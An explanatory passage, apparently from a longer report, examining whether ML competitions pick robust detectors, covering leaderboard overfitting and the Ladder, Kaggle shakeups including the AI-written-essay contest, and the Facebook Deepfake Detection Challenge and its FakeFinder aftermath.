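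Critics should welcome that, since it would test for distribution shift in a way entrants cannot prepare for. But the forgers active in those three months would never have seen the frozen detectors, so the test would still reveal little about adaptive attackers. It would also be hard to repeat. Sculley and colleagues accept this drawback because they consider a test leaked as soon as anyone has shared it online or sent it over a network to a model. Donoho, by contrast, wants everyone to be able to rerun everything. People who value contests can therefore disagree sharply about whether to publish the test.

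While the Deepfake Detection Challenge was still running, the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that advised on it, recommended stress tests in which one team attacks and another defends, according to *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)*. *DFGC 2022* (Peng, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) reports on a competition that included both makers and detectors of deepfakes.

The result of such a contest depends heavily on who attacks. Leibowicz and colleagues distinguish opponents who can invent new ways around a detector, those who can probe it and combine known methods, and those who can only use a ready-made app. Organisers also have to decide whether the attackers see the detector's code, its scores or only its verdicts. A detector that withstands a week of attacks from app users may still fail quickly against someone who can read its code.

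Contest attackers also face deadlines that a real forger does not, and repeating the contest may not solve this. Hardt's group studied benchmarks that alternate between training models and collecting new examples that defeat them. In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the group reports a proof that progress can stall after a few rounds. The proof does not show that stalling is common, so it is a reason to measure the gain from each round, but not to exclude attackers.

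**False alarms.** Organisers could also score detectors by how much harm their mistakes do to users. At the picture agency, where one portrait in a hundred is fake, suppose a missed fake does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm. Among 10,000 portraits, Birch's detector misses 10 fakes and raises 495 false alarms, so its harm score is 10 × 20 + 495 = 695. If Cedar's detector had a stricter cut-off, missed 20 fakes and raised only 50 false alarms, its score would be 20 × 20 + 50 = 450, making it the better purchase despite its lower AUC.

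This is probably the easiest of the reforms, since it needs no new data and no attackers. But somebody has to choose the number 20. A newspaper checking one sensational video would choose a very different number from a platform scanning every upload, so a contest that suits one may mislead the other. The reform also doesn't address the critics' main worry, because a detector with few false alarms can still be easy to fool.

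Marot and colleagues complain that many contests "shine briefly and are then forgotten". They want organisers to set aside resources for analysing the results, documenting the code and turning the contest into a lasting benchmark, and to prepare some of this before the contest starts. *Ten years of image analysis and machine learning competitions in dementia* (2021) reports that two past contests' websites had disappeared, so information had to be requested from the organisers.

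These proposals would preserve what people learned from a contest, but they wouldn't maintain the product. A sponsor who wants the product to last could withhold part of the prize until the team has kept it working for a year. Critics would answer that maintenance money sustains a weak tool as easily as a strong one, so the sponsor should try to break the tool before paying to maintain it.

### When nobody uses the winner

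Better contest rules help only if somebody uses what the contest produces. In 2017 Donoho wrote that a winning prediction rule is "essentially ready for immediate deployment", then added in a footnote that Netflix had never implemented the winning algorithm from its own $1 million contest. A better test set would probably not have changed that. On the view that adoption is the main problem, the obstacles are procurement, upkeep and staffing, and improving contests would change little.

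Leibowicz and colleagues describe users of detectors ranging from leading experts who spend a long time on a single video that could affect millions of people to platforms that run a detector billions of times with little human help. They also argue for attention to other measures, including app store policies and training for people who use forensic tools. Partnership on AI's *A Report on the Deepfake Detection Challenge* calls for giving journalists, fact-checkers and civil society groups outside the largest technology companies better access to detection tools while keeping the tools away from forgers, but a leaderboard does not control who gets access.

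Some questions also can't be answered by a detector alone. Tech Policy Press' *Five things 2025 taught us about AI deception and detection* describes a leaked call in which a Georgian clergyman, Archimandrite Dorote Yurashvili, apparently withdrew his support for protests. Fact-checkers wanted to know both whether AI had generated the audio and whether the speaker was really Yurashvili. Even a perfect deepfake detector would not have flagged a human impersonator. To identify the speaker, someone had to compare the voice with authentic recordings, which takes skill and time that a small newsroom may not have.

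A simple calculation shows both the appeal of this view and its flaw. Suppose contests produce 20 winning tools, five of them robust, and users adopt one winner in ten without knowing which are robust. On average, they would adopt 0.5 robust tools and 1.5 weak ones. Redesigning contests to double the number of robust winners would add another 0.5 robust tools in use. Raising adoption to four in ten instead would add 1.5, but it would also raise the number of weak tools in use from 1.5 to 6.

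Critics reply that easier adoption spreads whatever the contests select. Trained buyers could avoid this by testing tools before relying on them, but they would need attackers and realistic data. Reformers want to add both to contests, so an agency could reasonably pay for them once and use them in contests and in buyers' own tests.

### Where the positions part

Much of this disagreement is about facts, and evidence on five questions should change some minds.

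1. Do rankings hold on new data? Defenders who follow Hardt have the most to lose here. If a second test reshuffles the teams, a contest has failed to identify the better tool even without an opponent. If the order holds, critics should stop putting wins down to luck or tuning, although they could still doubt that it survives an attack.

2. Do winners work on real material? A large fall in accuracy would count against anyone who reads a contest score as a forecast, but Hardt expects one. Reformers need to show that the fall is smaller for winners of contests with shifted test data. If winners do well and newsrooms still leave them unused, the adoption view becomes much more plausible.

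3. Do winners survive attackers who adapt? Critics need more than a broken winner, since the losing entries might have broken sooner. Reformers would gain if tools from contests that included attackers held out longer than other tools. If everything falls at about the same speed, no choice of rules could have picked a robust winner, and the money should go to basic research on defences.

4. Do projects last? Abandoned code should not trouble defenders much if the participants stay in the field and others reuse the data. It should trouble them if the people leave as well. Reformers would want to know whether systems from long, well-funded contests such as the AI Cyber Challenge stay in use longer than weekend prototypes.

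5. Do funders follow the demo? If investors and agencies attack a product before they pay for it, the critics' fourth premise fails and a misleading contest is a cheap mistake. If they pay on the strength of the showing, Prince and Josh are right that start-ups multiply impact, but the direction of that impact depends on what the showing happened to select.

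## Whether leaderboard rankings survive a second test

Defenders of contests who follow Hardt expect teams to finish in roughly the same order when scored again on fresh data. Kaggle's records of public and private scores are a good place to check this. The cause of a change in the rankings matters as much as its size. Rankings can change because of luck in a small test, repeated tuning to the public score, or a private test set that differs in kind from the public one. Only in the last case can a buyer learn much about how a tool copes with unfamiliar material.

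### Luck on a finite test

Suppose a detector classifies 90% of pictures correctly in the long run. On a random test of 1,000 pictures its score will usually miss that figure by a little, and the typical size of the miss is the standard error:

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0095, or 0.95 percentage points

Suppose 100 teams enter detectors that all have a true score of 90%, and none has been tuned to the test. If their errors are independent, the highest score will be about 2.5 standard errors, or 2.4 points, above the true one. The ranking reflects only chance, so on a second test the leader will probably drop back to around 90%, and it has only a one in 100 chance of coming first again.

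Real entries face the same test cases and tend to fail on the same hard ones, so their scores rise and fall together and the leader's unearned advantage is smaller. If their errors were independent, any two of these detectors would disagree on 18% of the pictures. If they disagreed on only 4%, the advantage would shrink to about 1.1 points, which is still more than the gap between first and tenth place in many contests.

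A larger test set reduces the chance error in scores. Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online abuse, ran a Kaggle contest on detecting toxic comments in 2019. The contest's public and private test sets had 97,320 comments each, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification*. At 90% accuracy, the standard error on each set is only about 0.1 percentage points.

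Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, checked how much luck affected a real Kaggle contest to predict photo quality, which had 200 teams and 8,400 private test cases. They compared the public leaderboard's top entry with each of the next nine on the private data. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, only two of the nine differed significantly from the top entry. The best entries also tended to fail on the same photos.

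Rankings based on smaller tests can be much less reliable. *Simulating Leaderboard shakeups to give some context* describes a simulation that a competitor ran before the end of a contest on the platform AIcrowd. The competitor trained a model, scored it on about 60% of a test set of 1,448 cases and again on the other 40%, and repeated this 100 times. The two scores sometimes differed by as much as 10%, while less than 2% separated first place from twentieth on the actual leaderboard.

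### Tuning to the public score

Luck becomes a bigger problem when entrants can try again. Blum and Hardt describe an attack that lets an entrant climb a public leaderboard without solving the task. The entrant submits many lists of random yes-or-no answers. About half score slightly above 50% by chance, and the entrant keeps those and discards the rest. For each test case, the entrant then submits the most common answer among the lists they kept.

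Each surviving list agrees with the true labels a little more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. With 4,000 public test cases and 1,000 random lists, the combined answers should score about 61% on the public leaderboard. They would score about 50% on the private one, because the public scores contain no information about the private labels. The false gain grows with √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of public test cases.

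The private leaderboard protects the final result from this trick, but it does not stop honest teams from spending weeks chasing lucky scores. Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, compares each new entry's score with the team's best published score. If the new score is better by more than a set margin, the public leaderboard shows it, rounded to the nearest multiple of that margin. Otherwise, it shows the old score again.

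Suppose the margin is 0.01 and a team's published score is 0.94. If its next three versions score 0.943, 0.938 and 0.947, the team sees 0.94 each time and cannot tell which version was luckiest. If a fourth scores 0.953, the leaderboard shows 0.95. Small real improvements still count once they add up to more than the margin, because the server compares each new entry with the last published score.

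The Ladder's advantage grows with the number of submissions, k. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 makes the potential error from the random-list attack ten times as large on an ordinary leaderboard. The Ladder's guaranteed limit on the error rises by only about 26%, because it grows with the cube root of log k. Blum and Hardt also proved that no method can keep the worst-case error below the order of √(log k / n) on a test with n examples, so a finite test always leaves some error.

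They then tried a version that sets its own margin, using a statistical test of whether the new entry really beats the old one. It held up well against the attack. The rankings hardly changed when they reran the photo contest's 1,785 usable submissions through it. This is reassuring about the Ladder, but it suggests the photo contest had not needed it.

An entrant can weaken the Ladder's protection by using several accounts, because each account gets its own feedback. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test cases needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The Ladder would also do little to protect a detector in use, because a forger who keeps altering a fake only needs to know when it gets through and can do without an accurate score.

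### What 120 contests showed

In theory, tuning could make a leaderboard unreliable. To find out whether it usually does, Roelofs and colleagues studied 120 Kaggle classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions before the deadline. They treated a public score well above the private one as a possible sign of tuning.

They looked most closely at the 34 contests scored by plain accuracy, in three steps:

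1. They plotted every submission's private score against its public score. If teams were only tuning, later submissions would keep gaining on the public set while their private scores stood still.
2. They repeated this for the top 10% of submissions by public score, where tuning should be worst.
3. They calculated how often chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one they saw. For each submission they imagined taking all its mistakes and dividing the test cases at random into two sets of the same sizes as the real ones.

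In the first step, public gains were matched by private ones in 33 of the 34 contests, the largest of which had over 35,000 submissions. Among the top submissions, however, public and private scores differed by about one point in two of the four biggest contests, though in one of those the private scores were higher.

The third step did find signs of tuning. Gaps were often larger than chance would predict, and they were most consistent with chance for teams' first submissions and least consistent for the top 10%. But with hundreds of thousands of test cases, even a tiny gap is statistically significant. The calculation also treats submissions as independent, although many teams use the same standard software. Roelofs and colleagues concluded that tuning had done little harm. The other 86 contests, scored by AUC and similar measures, gave similar results, though Kaggle's data did not allow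 the third step for them.

Blum and Hardt had already suggested a reason. If entrants act on a score only when it clearly beats their previous best, they are in effect following the Ladder's rule on their own.

In five of the accuracy contests, the average gap fell outside the usual range of about two points either way. Three of these had very small test sets, one with only 90 public cases and the other two with only 209 and 100 private cases. A fourth had about 4,000 cases, but they were brain recordings from just seven people, so the test was effectively much smaller. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test cases as a reasonable minimum.

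The worst exception was a contest in which entrants had to identify the type of floor a robot was on from its sensor readings. The organisers confirmed that the public and private sets were not a simple random split. *Surface Type Classification for Autonomous Robot Indoor Navigation* (2019), which appears to describe the same data, describes trying 1,000 ways of dividing the cases and keeping the one that made the two sets most alike by a statistical measure. If this is the same contest, that precaution did not prevent the largest gap in the sample.

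These scores are strong evidence against the idea that leaderboards mostly reward tuning. But contests award prizes by rank, and a one-point change in score can still reorder the leaders when they are close.

*Kaggle Chronicles* (Bönisch and Losaria, 2025), a more recent study written quickly for a Kaggle hackathon, puts the average gap between public and private scores at 5–10%. It covers many kinds of contest and scoring formula, so this figure is not comparable with a two-point difference in accuracy.

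*KohakuRAG* (2026) analysed a contest in automated question answering with 66 teams. Scores generally fell on the private set, and teams with higher public scores tended to fall further, with a correlation of −0.389. Tuning to the public set could explain this pattern, but so could luck, because teams near the top have probably had more than their share of good luck. If chance is equally strong in both tests and accounts for 30% of the variation in public scores, chance alone would produce a correlation of −0.39. It would not explain why scores fell on average unless teams had picked whichever of their entries did best in public, which *KohakuRAG* considers part of the reason.

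### When the private set is different

Roelofs and colleagues suspected that distribution shift was a more pressing problem than tuning. Two of Bönisch and Losaria's examples fit that view. In one, a contest run with the trading firm Optiver, teams predicted the closing prices of hundreds of shares, and the private score came from market data recorded after submissions closed. Public scores approached perfection during the contest, while private scores improved only slightly.

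The other example, M5, was a contest to forecast Walmart's sales. Many leading teams multiplied their forecasts by 1.02 to 1.05 because sales had been rising and usually rose in June. Sales did not rise in June 2016, and those teams dropped down the ranking. The multipliers were a form of tuning, but they would have helped if the trend had continued.

*A Large Multi-Target Dataset of Common Bengali Handwritten Graphemes* (2020), written by the organisers of a contest on recognising handwritten Bengali, reports that some teams reached a high private score but then lost ground as they kept adjusting their models to the public set. The test also included written forms missing from the training data, which made their losses worse.

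### The contest on AI-written essays

From October 2023 to January 2024, Kaggle hosted a contest more closely related to AI safety. Teams had to distinguish essays written by school students from essays written by language models, and Kaggle scored them by AUC. The training data contained almost no AI-written essays, so teams had to generate their own or use other people's. More than 3,700 teams entered.

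Rankings changed a great deal between the public and private test sets. CLIST, a site that tracks programming contests, gives the changes for 14 entrants across two pages, *Standings LLM* and a listing for a second group of users. The 14 are not a random sample, but all of them scored lower on the private set. The median fall was about 0.07, and the median change in rank was about 260 places. The entrant who finished 8th climbed 1,023 places while losing only 0.006. Another, who described the experience in a write-up, fell from 138th to 1,620th.

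Many teams had built on the same public method, which was based on how often short sequences of characters or word fragments occurred in an essay. They took the list of sequences from the test essays themselves, and one successful entrant admitted that this amounted to leaking information from the test. Anyone with thousands of unlabeled test essays could do this, but a teacher with one suspicious essay could not.

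The entrant who came 21st reported a final public score of 0.986 and a private score of 0.932. The write-up suggests that tuning did not cause the difference. The gap was already larger in an early version using the shared method, which scored about 0.976 in public and about 0.90 in private. The entrant then took the test essays with the model's most confident predictions and added them to the training data, using those predictions as labels. This raised both scores and narrowed the gap.

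The runner-up's results support the same conclusion. This entrant trained a language model on about half a million pairs of human and AI texts on many subjects. The first version scored 0.916 in public, which would have looked uncompetitive on the leaderboard, but 0.967 in private. The final version scored 0.967 and 0.983. Tuning to the public set cannot explain why a detector does five points better on the private one. With more than 9,000 test essays, luck is also unlikely to explain such large movements in opposite directions, unless one of the sets had very few essays of one kind.

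The most likely explanation is that the private essays were different in a way that hurt the shared method and helped detectors with broader training. We cannot tell from the scores whether the difference lay in the topics, the language models or the random typing errors that entrants found in the AI-written essays. The winner's code, *llm-detect-ai*, fine-tunes a wide range of language models to write like students, then trains a detector on their essays.

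Tuning hurt teams when they chose which entries to submit for final scoring. The 21st-placed entrant did not select a version that had a slightly lower public score, 0.982, but scored 0.957 in private. The 121st-placed team describes a similar case in its notes, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Kaggle-LLM-Detect_AI_Generated_Text*. The team chose an entry that scored 0.970 in public and 0.907 in private. After the deadline, it found that a different mixture of models, with an almost identical public score of 0.969, would have scored 0.929 in private.

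This shakeup partly vindicates the contest, because the private set moved the ranking towards detectors that still worked after a change, as a school or newsroom would need. A contest that stopped at the public leaderboard would have rewarded the wrong method. But language models from 2023 wrote the essays, so a good result on them is no longer much evidence of how well a detector works on text from the models of late 2026.

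### Toxic comments and personal data

Jigsaw's contests include both extremes. Public and private scores were close in the first, held in 2018, which asked teams to label Wikipedia comments as toxic, threatening, insulting and so on. *toxic comments classification*, a competitor's code page, gives the best public score as 0.9890 and the best private score as 0.9885. Another competitor wrote in *Learning and Reflection from the Jigsaw Toxic Comment Classification Challenge* (2018) that all but one of the team's models scored slightly lower in private. The exception was a simple word-counting baseline, which rose from 0.9813 to 0.9821.

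The fourth contest, which closed in early 2022, was very different. Teams had no training data and had to score about 14,000 comments for toxicity. The organisers compared those scores with human judgements of which comment in a pair was worse, according to SJSU's *Kaggle Competition Jigsaw Rate Severity of Toxic Comments*. *Jigsaw Rate Severity of Toxic Comments* (2022), by the competitor who finished 40th out of 2,302, reports that most of the top 50 had risen by more than 1,000 places.

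The public leaderboard in that contest used only 5% of the test data, which would be about 700 comments. Large language models did better than simple word-counting models on the competitor's own practice data but worse on the public leaderboard, and teams that trusted the leaderboard did worse as a result. This reversal does not prove that the public comments were different in kind, because a small sample can favour a whole family of similar models by luck.

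The Learning Agency Lab, which organised the essay contest, also ran a contest on finding personal data in text, which ended three months later, in April 2024. Its leaderboard was much steadier. For seven entrants in CLIST's *Standings The Learning Agency Lab* and six more in another CLIST listing, the median change in score was 0.013 and the median change in rank was 53 places, and some scores rose. The organiser alone therefore does not explain the upheaval in the essay contest.

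### What a steady ranking leaves open

A small shakeup means that the test was probably large enough, that tuning did not distort the result much, and that the public and private sets were alike. But a toxicity filter can keep its rank on comments from the same website and years and still fail on next year's slang or on insults misspelled to evade it.

A large change in rankings on the second test is harder to interpret. If luck reordered leaders of nearly equal quality, the buyer loses little by choosing any of them. In the essay contest, however, the change exposed a weakness that the public test had missed. The leading teams in the 2020 deepfake contest also changed places. In both contests, the reason for the change matters more than the number of places teams moved.

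AI-text detectors can score well on familiar material and still do badly on text from new sources. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) tested detectors on text from sources they had not trained on. One detector had a strong AUC but, at a usable cut-off, labeled most human writing from those sources as AI-written. Training on more sources did not solve the problem.

Organisers could find out why rankings change by publishing two rankings based on private test cases, one using cases from the same source as the public set and one using cases from new sources. If the order changed on the first, that would suggest luck or tuning to the public set. If it changed only on the second, the likely cause would be distribution shift, and a buyer who needs to check unfamiliar material should give more weight to that ranking.

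## The Deepfake Detection Challenge of 2019 and 2020

Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge shows unusually clearly how a contest picks its winner. The organisers published most of the data and the leading teams' scores on each half of the final test, and they helped the winners release their code. The fakes date from 2019, so the scores are out of date, but detection is still a problem. In 2025 researchers tested 16 leading detectors and found none that could reliably identify real-world deepfakes, according to CSIRO's *Research reveals major vulnerabilities in deepfake detectors* (2025).

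### A test in two halves

Facebook announced the contest in September 2019 with Microsoft, the Partnership on AI and researchers from eight universities. The prizes totaled $1 million, half of it for first place. VentureBeat reported that Mike Schroepfer put Facebook's contribution to the whole project at roughly $10 million.

*The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020) explains how the organisers made the test. Facebook filmed 3,426 paid actors who had agreed to let software alter their faces, then swapped faces between actors who looked alike. The training set contained 119,154 ten-second clips, about 84% of them fake. Most of the fakes came from the same family of programs as most deepfakes then in circulation. Facebook also used some cruder methods to represent low-effort forgeries.

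Teams started in December 2019 and submitted code instead of predictions, so they never saw the test clips. The public leaderboard used 4,000 clips, half of them fake, showing actors who did not appear in the training data. By the deadline on 31 March 2020, the organisers had counted 2,114 teams and 35,109 models, but Packt's *Introducing the competition* gives totals of 2,265 teams and 8,951 submissions.

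Each team could enter two models for the final ranking. Facebook ran these on 10,000 private clips, again half fake. Half of the clips showed another new group of actors, and the other half came from the internet. Facebook also added blur, noise, moving pictures and other disturbances, and used a few of them only in the private test. A flower-crown filter that covered only part of the forehead was the hardest overlay for detectors, while a dog mask over the nose and mouth was one of the easier ones.

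This was a serious attempt to find out whether detectors work on new material. But the test was static, because Facebook chose the disturbances without tailoring them to individual entries.

### Two percentages from two models

Meta AI's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020) reports that the best model on the public test reached 82.56% accuracy. The winning model, built by the engineer Selim Seferbekov, reached 65.18% on the private test.

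These are different models, since Seferbekov had ranked only fourth in public testing, so the 17-point gap between them does not measure any single detector's drop in accuracy. Some coverage confused the two. VentureBeat's headline credited the winners with 82% accuracy, and Schroepfer had told reporters the same thing.

It is also unclear what the percentages measure. Meta AI calls them accuracy, and Facebook AI, on its page for the dataset, calls the same numbers "average precision", a different metric, but the arithmetic suggests that they are neither.

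The contest ranked teams by log loss, with lower scores being better. The loss on each clip is −ln(p), where p is the probability the detector assigned to the clip's true label, and the final score is the average over all clips. The loss is about 0.11 when p is 0.9, 0.69 when p is 0.5, and 4.6 when p is 0.01.

Seferbekov's final log loss was 0.42798, and e^(−0.42798) is 0.6518, which matches the published 65.18%. Facebook seems to have converted the log loss into a percentage. If so, the figure is a kind of average of the probabilities the detector assigned to the correct answers, not the share of clips it classified correctly. A detector that assigned the correct answer a probability of 0.6518 on every clip would get the same figure without making a mistake. Seferbekov's detector certainly made mistakes, but it probably classified more than 65% of the clips correctly, because a few confident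 errors can raise the log loss a lot.

### Where the points went

Dolhansky and colleagues also report the five winners' losses on each half of the private test.

| Team | Public rank | Loss on actor clips | Loss on internet clips | Overall loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selim Seferbekov | 4 | 0.1983 | 0.6605 | 0.4279 |
| WM | 37 | 0.1787 | 0.6805 | 0.4284 |
| NTechLab | 6 | 0.1703 | 0.7039 | 0.4345 |
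| Eighteen Years Old | 10 | 0.1882 | 0.6831 | 0.4347 |
| The Medics | 17 | 0.2157 | 0.6621 | 0.4371 |

If the best public score of 82.56% is also a converted log loss, it corresponds to a loss of 0.192. That is in the middle of the winners' range on the private actor clips, so the new actors and extra filters seem to have hurt performance little. Almost all of the fall came from the internet clips, which points to distribution shift, rather than tuning, as the main cause.

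On the internet clips, four of the five winners scored only slightly better than a program that answers 0.5 every time, and NTechLab scored slightly worse. The detectors had still learned something useful, since the best models reached an AUC of 0.734 on these clips, well above the 0.5 that guessing would give. But their predictions were often much too confident, which log loss penalizes heavily. A team could have improved its score on unfamiliar clips by moving all its answers towards 0.5, without getting any better at telling fakes from genuine footage.

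The choice of test material and scoring rule therefore strongly influenced who won. Among these five, NTechLab would have come first on actor clips alone, with Seferbekov fourth, but last on internet clips alone. Yet if a newsroom had set each detector's cut-off to catch a moderate share of the internet fakes, about 82% of the clips NTechLab flagged would have been fake, compared with 76% for Seferbekov and 63% for Eighteen Years Old.

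The top five teams' order on the internet clips is nearly the reverse of their order on the actor clips. Some of that comes from looking only at the top five, which leaves out teams that did badly on both. Even so, it is hard to argue that a good result on Facebook's own footage identified the best detector for anyone else's.

The organisers were more hopeful. Submissions with good public scores tended to have good private ones, and models that did well on actor clips tended to do well on internet clips. Kahn (2020), in *Facebook contest shows just how hard it is to detect deepfakes*, reports that Facebook's researchers took this as a sign that the same techniques would work in the real world. Lomnitz and Hampel-Arias, in *DeepFake Detection Challenge, Pt. II*, describe an entry that fits this view. Its log loss rose from 0.44 in public to 0.56 in private, but it fell only one place in the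 ranking.

But only about 60% of submissions scored at least as well as answering 0.5 every time, so much of the correlation could come from the gap between working detectors and broken ones. The correlation provides little evidence about the order of the top detectors, which are the ones a buyer would consider.

The margin at the top was also tiny, with Seferbekov beating WM by 0.00044 per clip, or 4.4 over the whole test. WM would have won if Seferbekov's detector had given the correct answer a probability of only 1% on a single clip that it actually judged correctly and confidently. In *Assessment Framework for Deepfake Detection in Real-world Situations*, Lu and Ebrahimi (2023) similarly think that removing a few fakes or blurring the clips slightly more could have changed the order. They propose measuring separately how each detector performs under each kind of damage, at several levels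 of severity.

### What kind of detector the rules favoured

Meta AI reports that all five winners used EfficientNet, a family of image-recognition networks already trained on ordinary photographs. Most of the leading teams combined several networks. The organisers' paper, however, describes WM's entry as based on a different network, Xception.

The Medics relied largely on networks that analyse a series of frames together. They wrote on their project page, GitHub's *DFDC*, that they expected this approach to generalise better to unfamiliar kinds of deepfake. They had the worst loss of the five on actor clips and the second best on internet clips. This fits their expectation, though one team's result is weak evidence.

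None of the top entries used traditional forensic methods, such as checking for the pattern of noise that a camera's sensor leaves in its pictures. Meta AI suggests that such methods may not work on this material, or that few entrants knew how to use them. The results cannot settle which explanation is right, because a method's absence from the top entries is evidence against it only if someone competent entered it.

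The winners also ignored sound. Lomnitz and Hampel-Arias combined video frames with audio and an analysis of the frequencies in each image. Their score improved with each addition, but detectors that used only frames still beat theirs. Detecting a false voice would matter very much to someone checking a suspicious recording of a politician, but it did not improve a detector's score in the contest, because the organisers had swapped some actors' voices without counting those clips as deepfakes.

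Entries also had to be fast, because their code had only 90 hours to process the 10,000 private clips, or about 32 seconds per clip. Even a team of Facebook's own researchers, who could not win a prize, missed the final leaderboard because of running-time problems. Seferbekov wrote in his project notes, which appear on kandi's *dfdc_deepfake_challenge*, that he chose his face-finding program because of the time limits. He also gave up on more complex ideas because they "did not work so well on public leaderboard". The public test contained no internet clips, so its scores could not have shown whether those ideas would help with such clips, where the detectors were weakest.

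### The team that lost first place

Facebook announced the final result in June 2020. Seferbekov had moved up to first place because Facebook had disqualified the top two entries in the provisional ranking, both of which had used outside data.

Synced's *Facebook and Kaggle Face Backlash After Disqualifying Apparent ‘Deepfake Detection Challenge’ Winner* reports that the provisional leader, a team called All Faces Are Real, had trained its detector partly on faces from a public collection of Flickr photos and from YouTube videos with licences that allow commercial use. The rules permitted outside data if it was available to everyone for free and the team announced it on the contest forum. The team said it had met both conditions.

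Facebook and Kaggle relied on a different part of the rules, which covered the paperwork for winning entries. They asked the team for permission from each person in the pictures. The team had no such permission and could not find out who the people were.

Facebook's concern was reasonable. It had paid thousands of actors partly so that nobody's face would end up in the dataset without consent, and a copyright licence from a video's uploader does not mean that everyone in it consented. But the organisers had not made the requirement clear. Several entrants had asked about outside data during the contest, and one of Seferbekov's questions about YouTube videos went unanswered for three months. All Faces Are Real stayed on the final leaderboard in seventh place, perhaps because each team could submit two entries.

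Both provisional leaders had used outside data, which is some evidence that more varied faces help with unfamiliar clips, the main difficulty of the test. The prize then went to the best detector whose training data met Facebook's legal requirements. A sponsor may well want that, but it is not the same as the best detector entered.

### Weighted precision

Half of the test clips were fake. On a social network, Dolhansky and colleagues point out, there may be less than one deepfake for every million genuine videos. To estimate how a detector would fare there, they propose a measure called weighted precision:

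weighted precision = TP / (TP + αFP)

TP is the number of fakes the detector catches, and FP is the number of genuine videos it wrongly flags. The factor α adjusts for the test having fewer genuine videos per fake than real use. It is the number of genuine videos per fake in real use divided by the number per fake in the test.

Take a detector as good as Birch's in the picture agency's contest, which would catch 900 of 1,000 fakes and wrongly flag 50 of 1,000 genuine items. Suppose that a platform has one fake for every 10,000 genuine videos. The test had equal numbers of each, so α is 10,000:

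900 / (900 + 10,000 × 50) = 900 / 500,900 ≈ 0.0018

Only about 0.18% of the alarms, or one in 557, would be correct. The organisers' own graph uses a much lower α of 100, which would raise the same detector's precision to about 15%.

At α = 10,000, half of a detector's alarms would be right only if it flagged no more than 9 genuine videos in every 100,000. The private test had only 5,000 genuine clips, so a single false alarm meant a rate of 20 in 100,000. A detector that flagged none of them might still flag too many genuine videos in use, so no ranking on this test could have shown that a detector was ready to scan every upload.

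The 5% false-alarm rate in the example also favors the detector. When Seferbekov's detector was set to catch 90% of the internet fakes, only 54% of its alarms were right. If half of the internet clips were fake, it must have flagged about 77% of the genuine ones. With α = 10,000, about one alarm in 8,600 would be right.

The organisers knew about this problem but still ranked teams by log loss, because weighted precision can be extremely small and somewhat noisy, and they only needed to compare the entries with each other. That is a fair way to run a research contest. A detector can also be useful when the base rate is much higher, such as when an expert who already has reason to doubt a video uses the result as one piece of evidence. Schroepfer told reporters that even imperfect detectors could deter less skilled forgers and reduce the work of Facebook's human reviewers.

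### After the prizes

After the contest, researchers at Oxford, the Technical University of Munich and the National University of Singapore attacked the winning models. Meta AI reports that they found ways to cause both false alarms and missed fakes, but gives no success rates. Facebook sensibly wanted to know where the models were weak before it released them. But the attacks came too late to affect the ranking, so no team gained anything in the contest by preparing for them.

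Facebook's researchers then compared how well the winning detectors worked on different groups of people. *Towards Measuring Fairness in AI* (Hazirbas, Bitton and colleagues, 2021) matched 4,945 private test clips with the actors' age, gender and skin tone. All five winners had a higher log loss on actors with the darkest skin than on those with the lightest. WM's loss, for example, rose from 0.110 to 0.202. The winners also differed in how often they labelled genuine clips as fake. Seferbekov's detector did so 246 times, compared with 142 for NTechLab's. A platform worried about accusing honest users might therefore have been better off with NTechLab's detector, which placed third.

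Kahn reports that Schroepfer expected Facebook's engineers to borrow ideas from the winning software but not to run the same code, partly because forgers could study it. The contest required the winner to publish his code, which helped other researchers but made the detector less attractive to Facebook, which had paid for it.

The contest's data did reach a working product. In November 2020, Meta AI's *Here's how we're using AI to help detect misinformation* (2020) described a deepfake detector already in use on Facebook, which combined eight EfficientNet networks trained on the contest's videos. Whenever the system caught a new kind of deepfake, Facebook generated similar examples and trained the detector on those too. This supports the defenders' view that a contest's by-products can matter more than its winner, but the company published no accuracy figures, so outsiders cannot judge how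 well the detector worked. Seven months later, Fortune (2021) wrote that Facebook had not revealed whether it used automated software to look for deepfakes, though the magazine may have missed the earlier announcement.

In 2021, IQT Labs combined the five winning models with the winner of another contest in a tool called FakeFinder. IQT Labs was the research group of In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that works for US intelligence agencies. A user uploaded a video through a web page and got a score from each model. The developers thought contests could produce models that do well on static datasets, but that someone still had to make those models usable.

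A different team at the same organisation audited the tool between July and September 2021. Brennen and Ashley, in *AI Assurance*, report three main findings:

1. FakeFinder was really a face-swap detector. The contest models had trained only on swapped faces, as far as the auditors could tell, and nothing in the tool warned users about this. An analyst could easily have taken a low score as evidence that a video was genuine when somebody had faked it in another way.

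2. Its mistakes fell unevenly on different groups. IQT Labs and a law firm tested two of the models on a small sample of clips, which they had labelled by eye. NTechLab's model wrongly flagged East Asian faces at more than six times the rate for White faces. Seferbekov's model was also much less accurate on test clips than on training clips.

3. The software was a prototype. The auditors found a flaw that let a stranger take over the whole system without logging in, and another that gave access to the detection models.

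The contest could not have revealed the security flaws, because they were in the code that IQT Labs had built around the models. But the flaws do show how much work was still needed to turn a winning entry into a tool that an agency could trust. To their credit, the auditors published these findings about their own colleagues' product and recommended fixing the biases before anyone used the product to make decisions.

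FakeFinder's owner archived the code in January 2023, according to a notice on GitHub. NDU Press (2025) describes a classroom exercise in which military students spend 90 minutes practising how to respond when an AI tool goes wrong. The tool is a fictional deepfake detector, also called FakeFinder.

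## How detectors fare on material in circulation

The winners of Facebook's contest did worst on clips from the internet, the part of the test closest to what people share. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups tested newer detectors on deepfakes in circulation, or on imitations of them, and most of the detectors scored far below their published results.

Few of these detectors had won a contest. Most came from academic papers, some from companies and three from a US defence programme. Contests are therefore only one possible cause of the gap the studies show between detectors' performance in the laboratory and on material in circulation.

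### Fakes that people had already flagged

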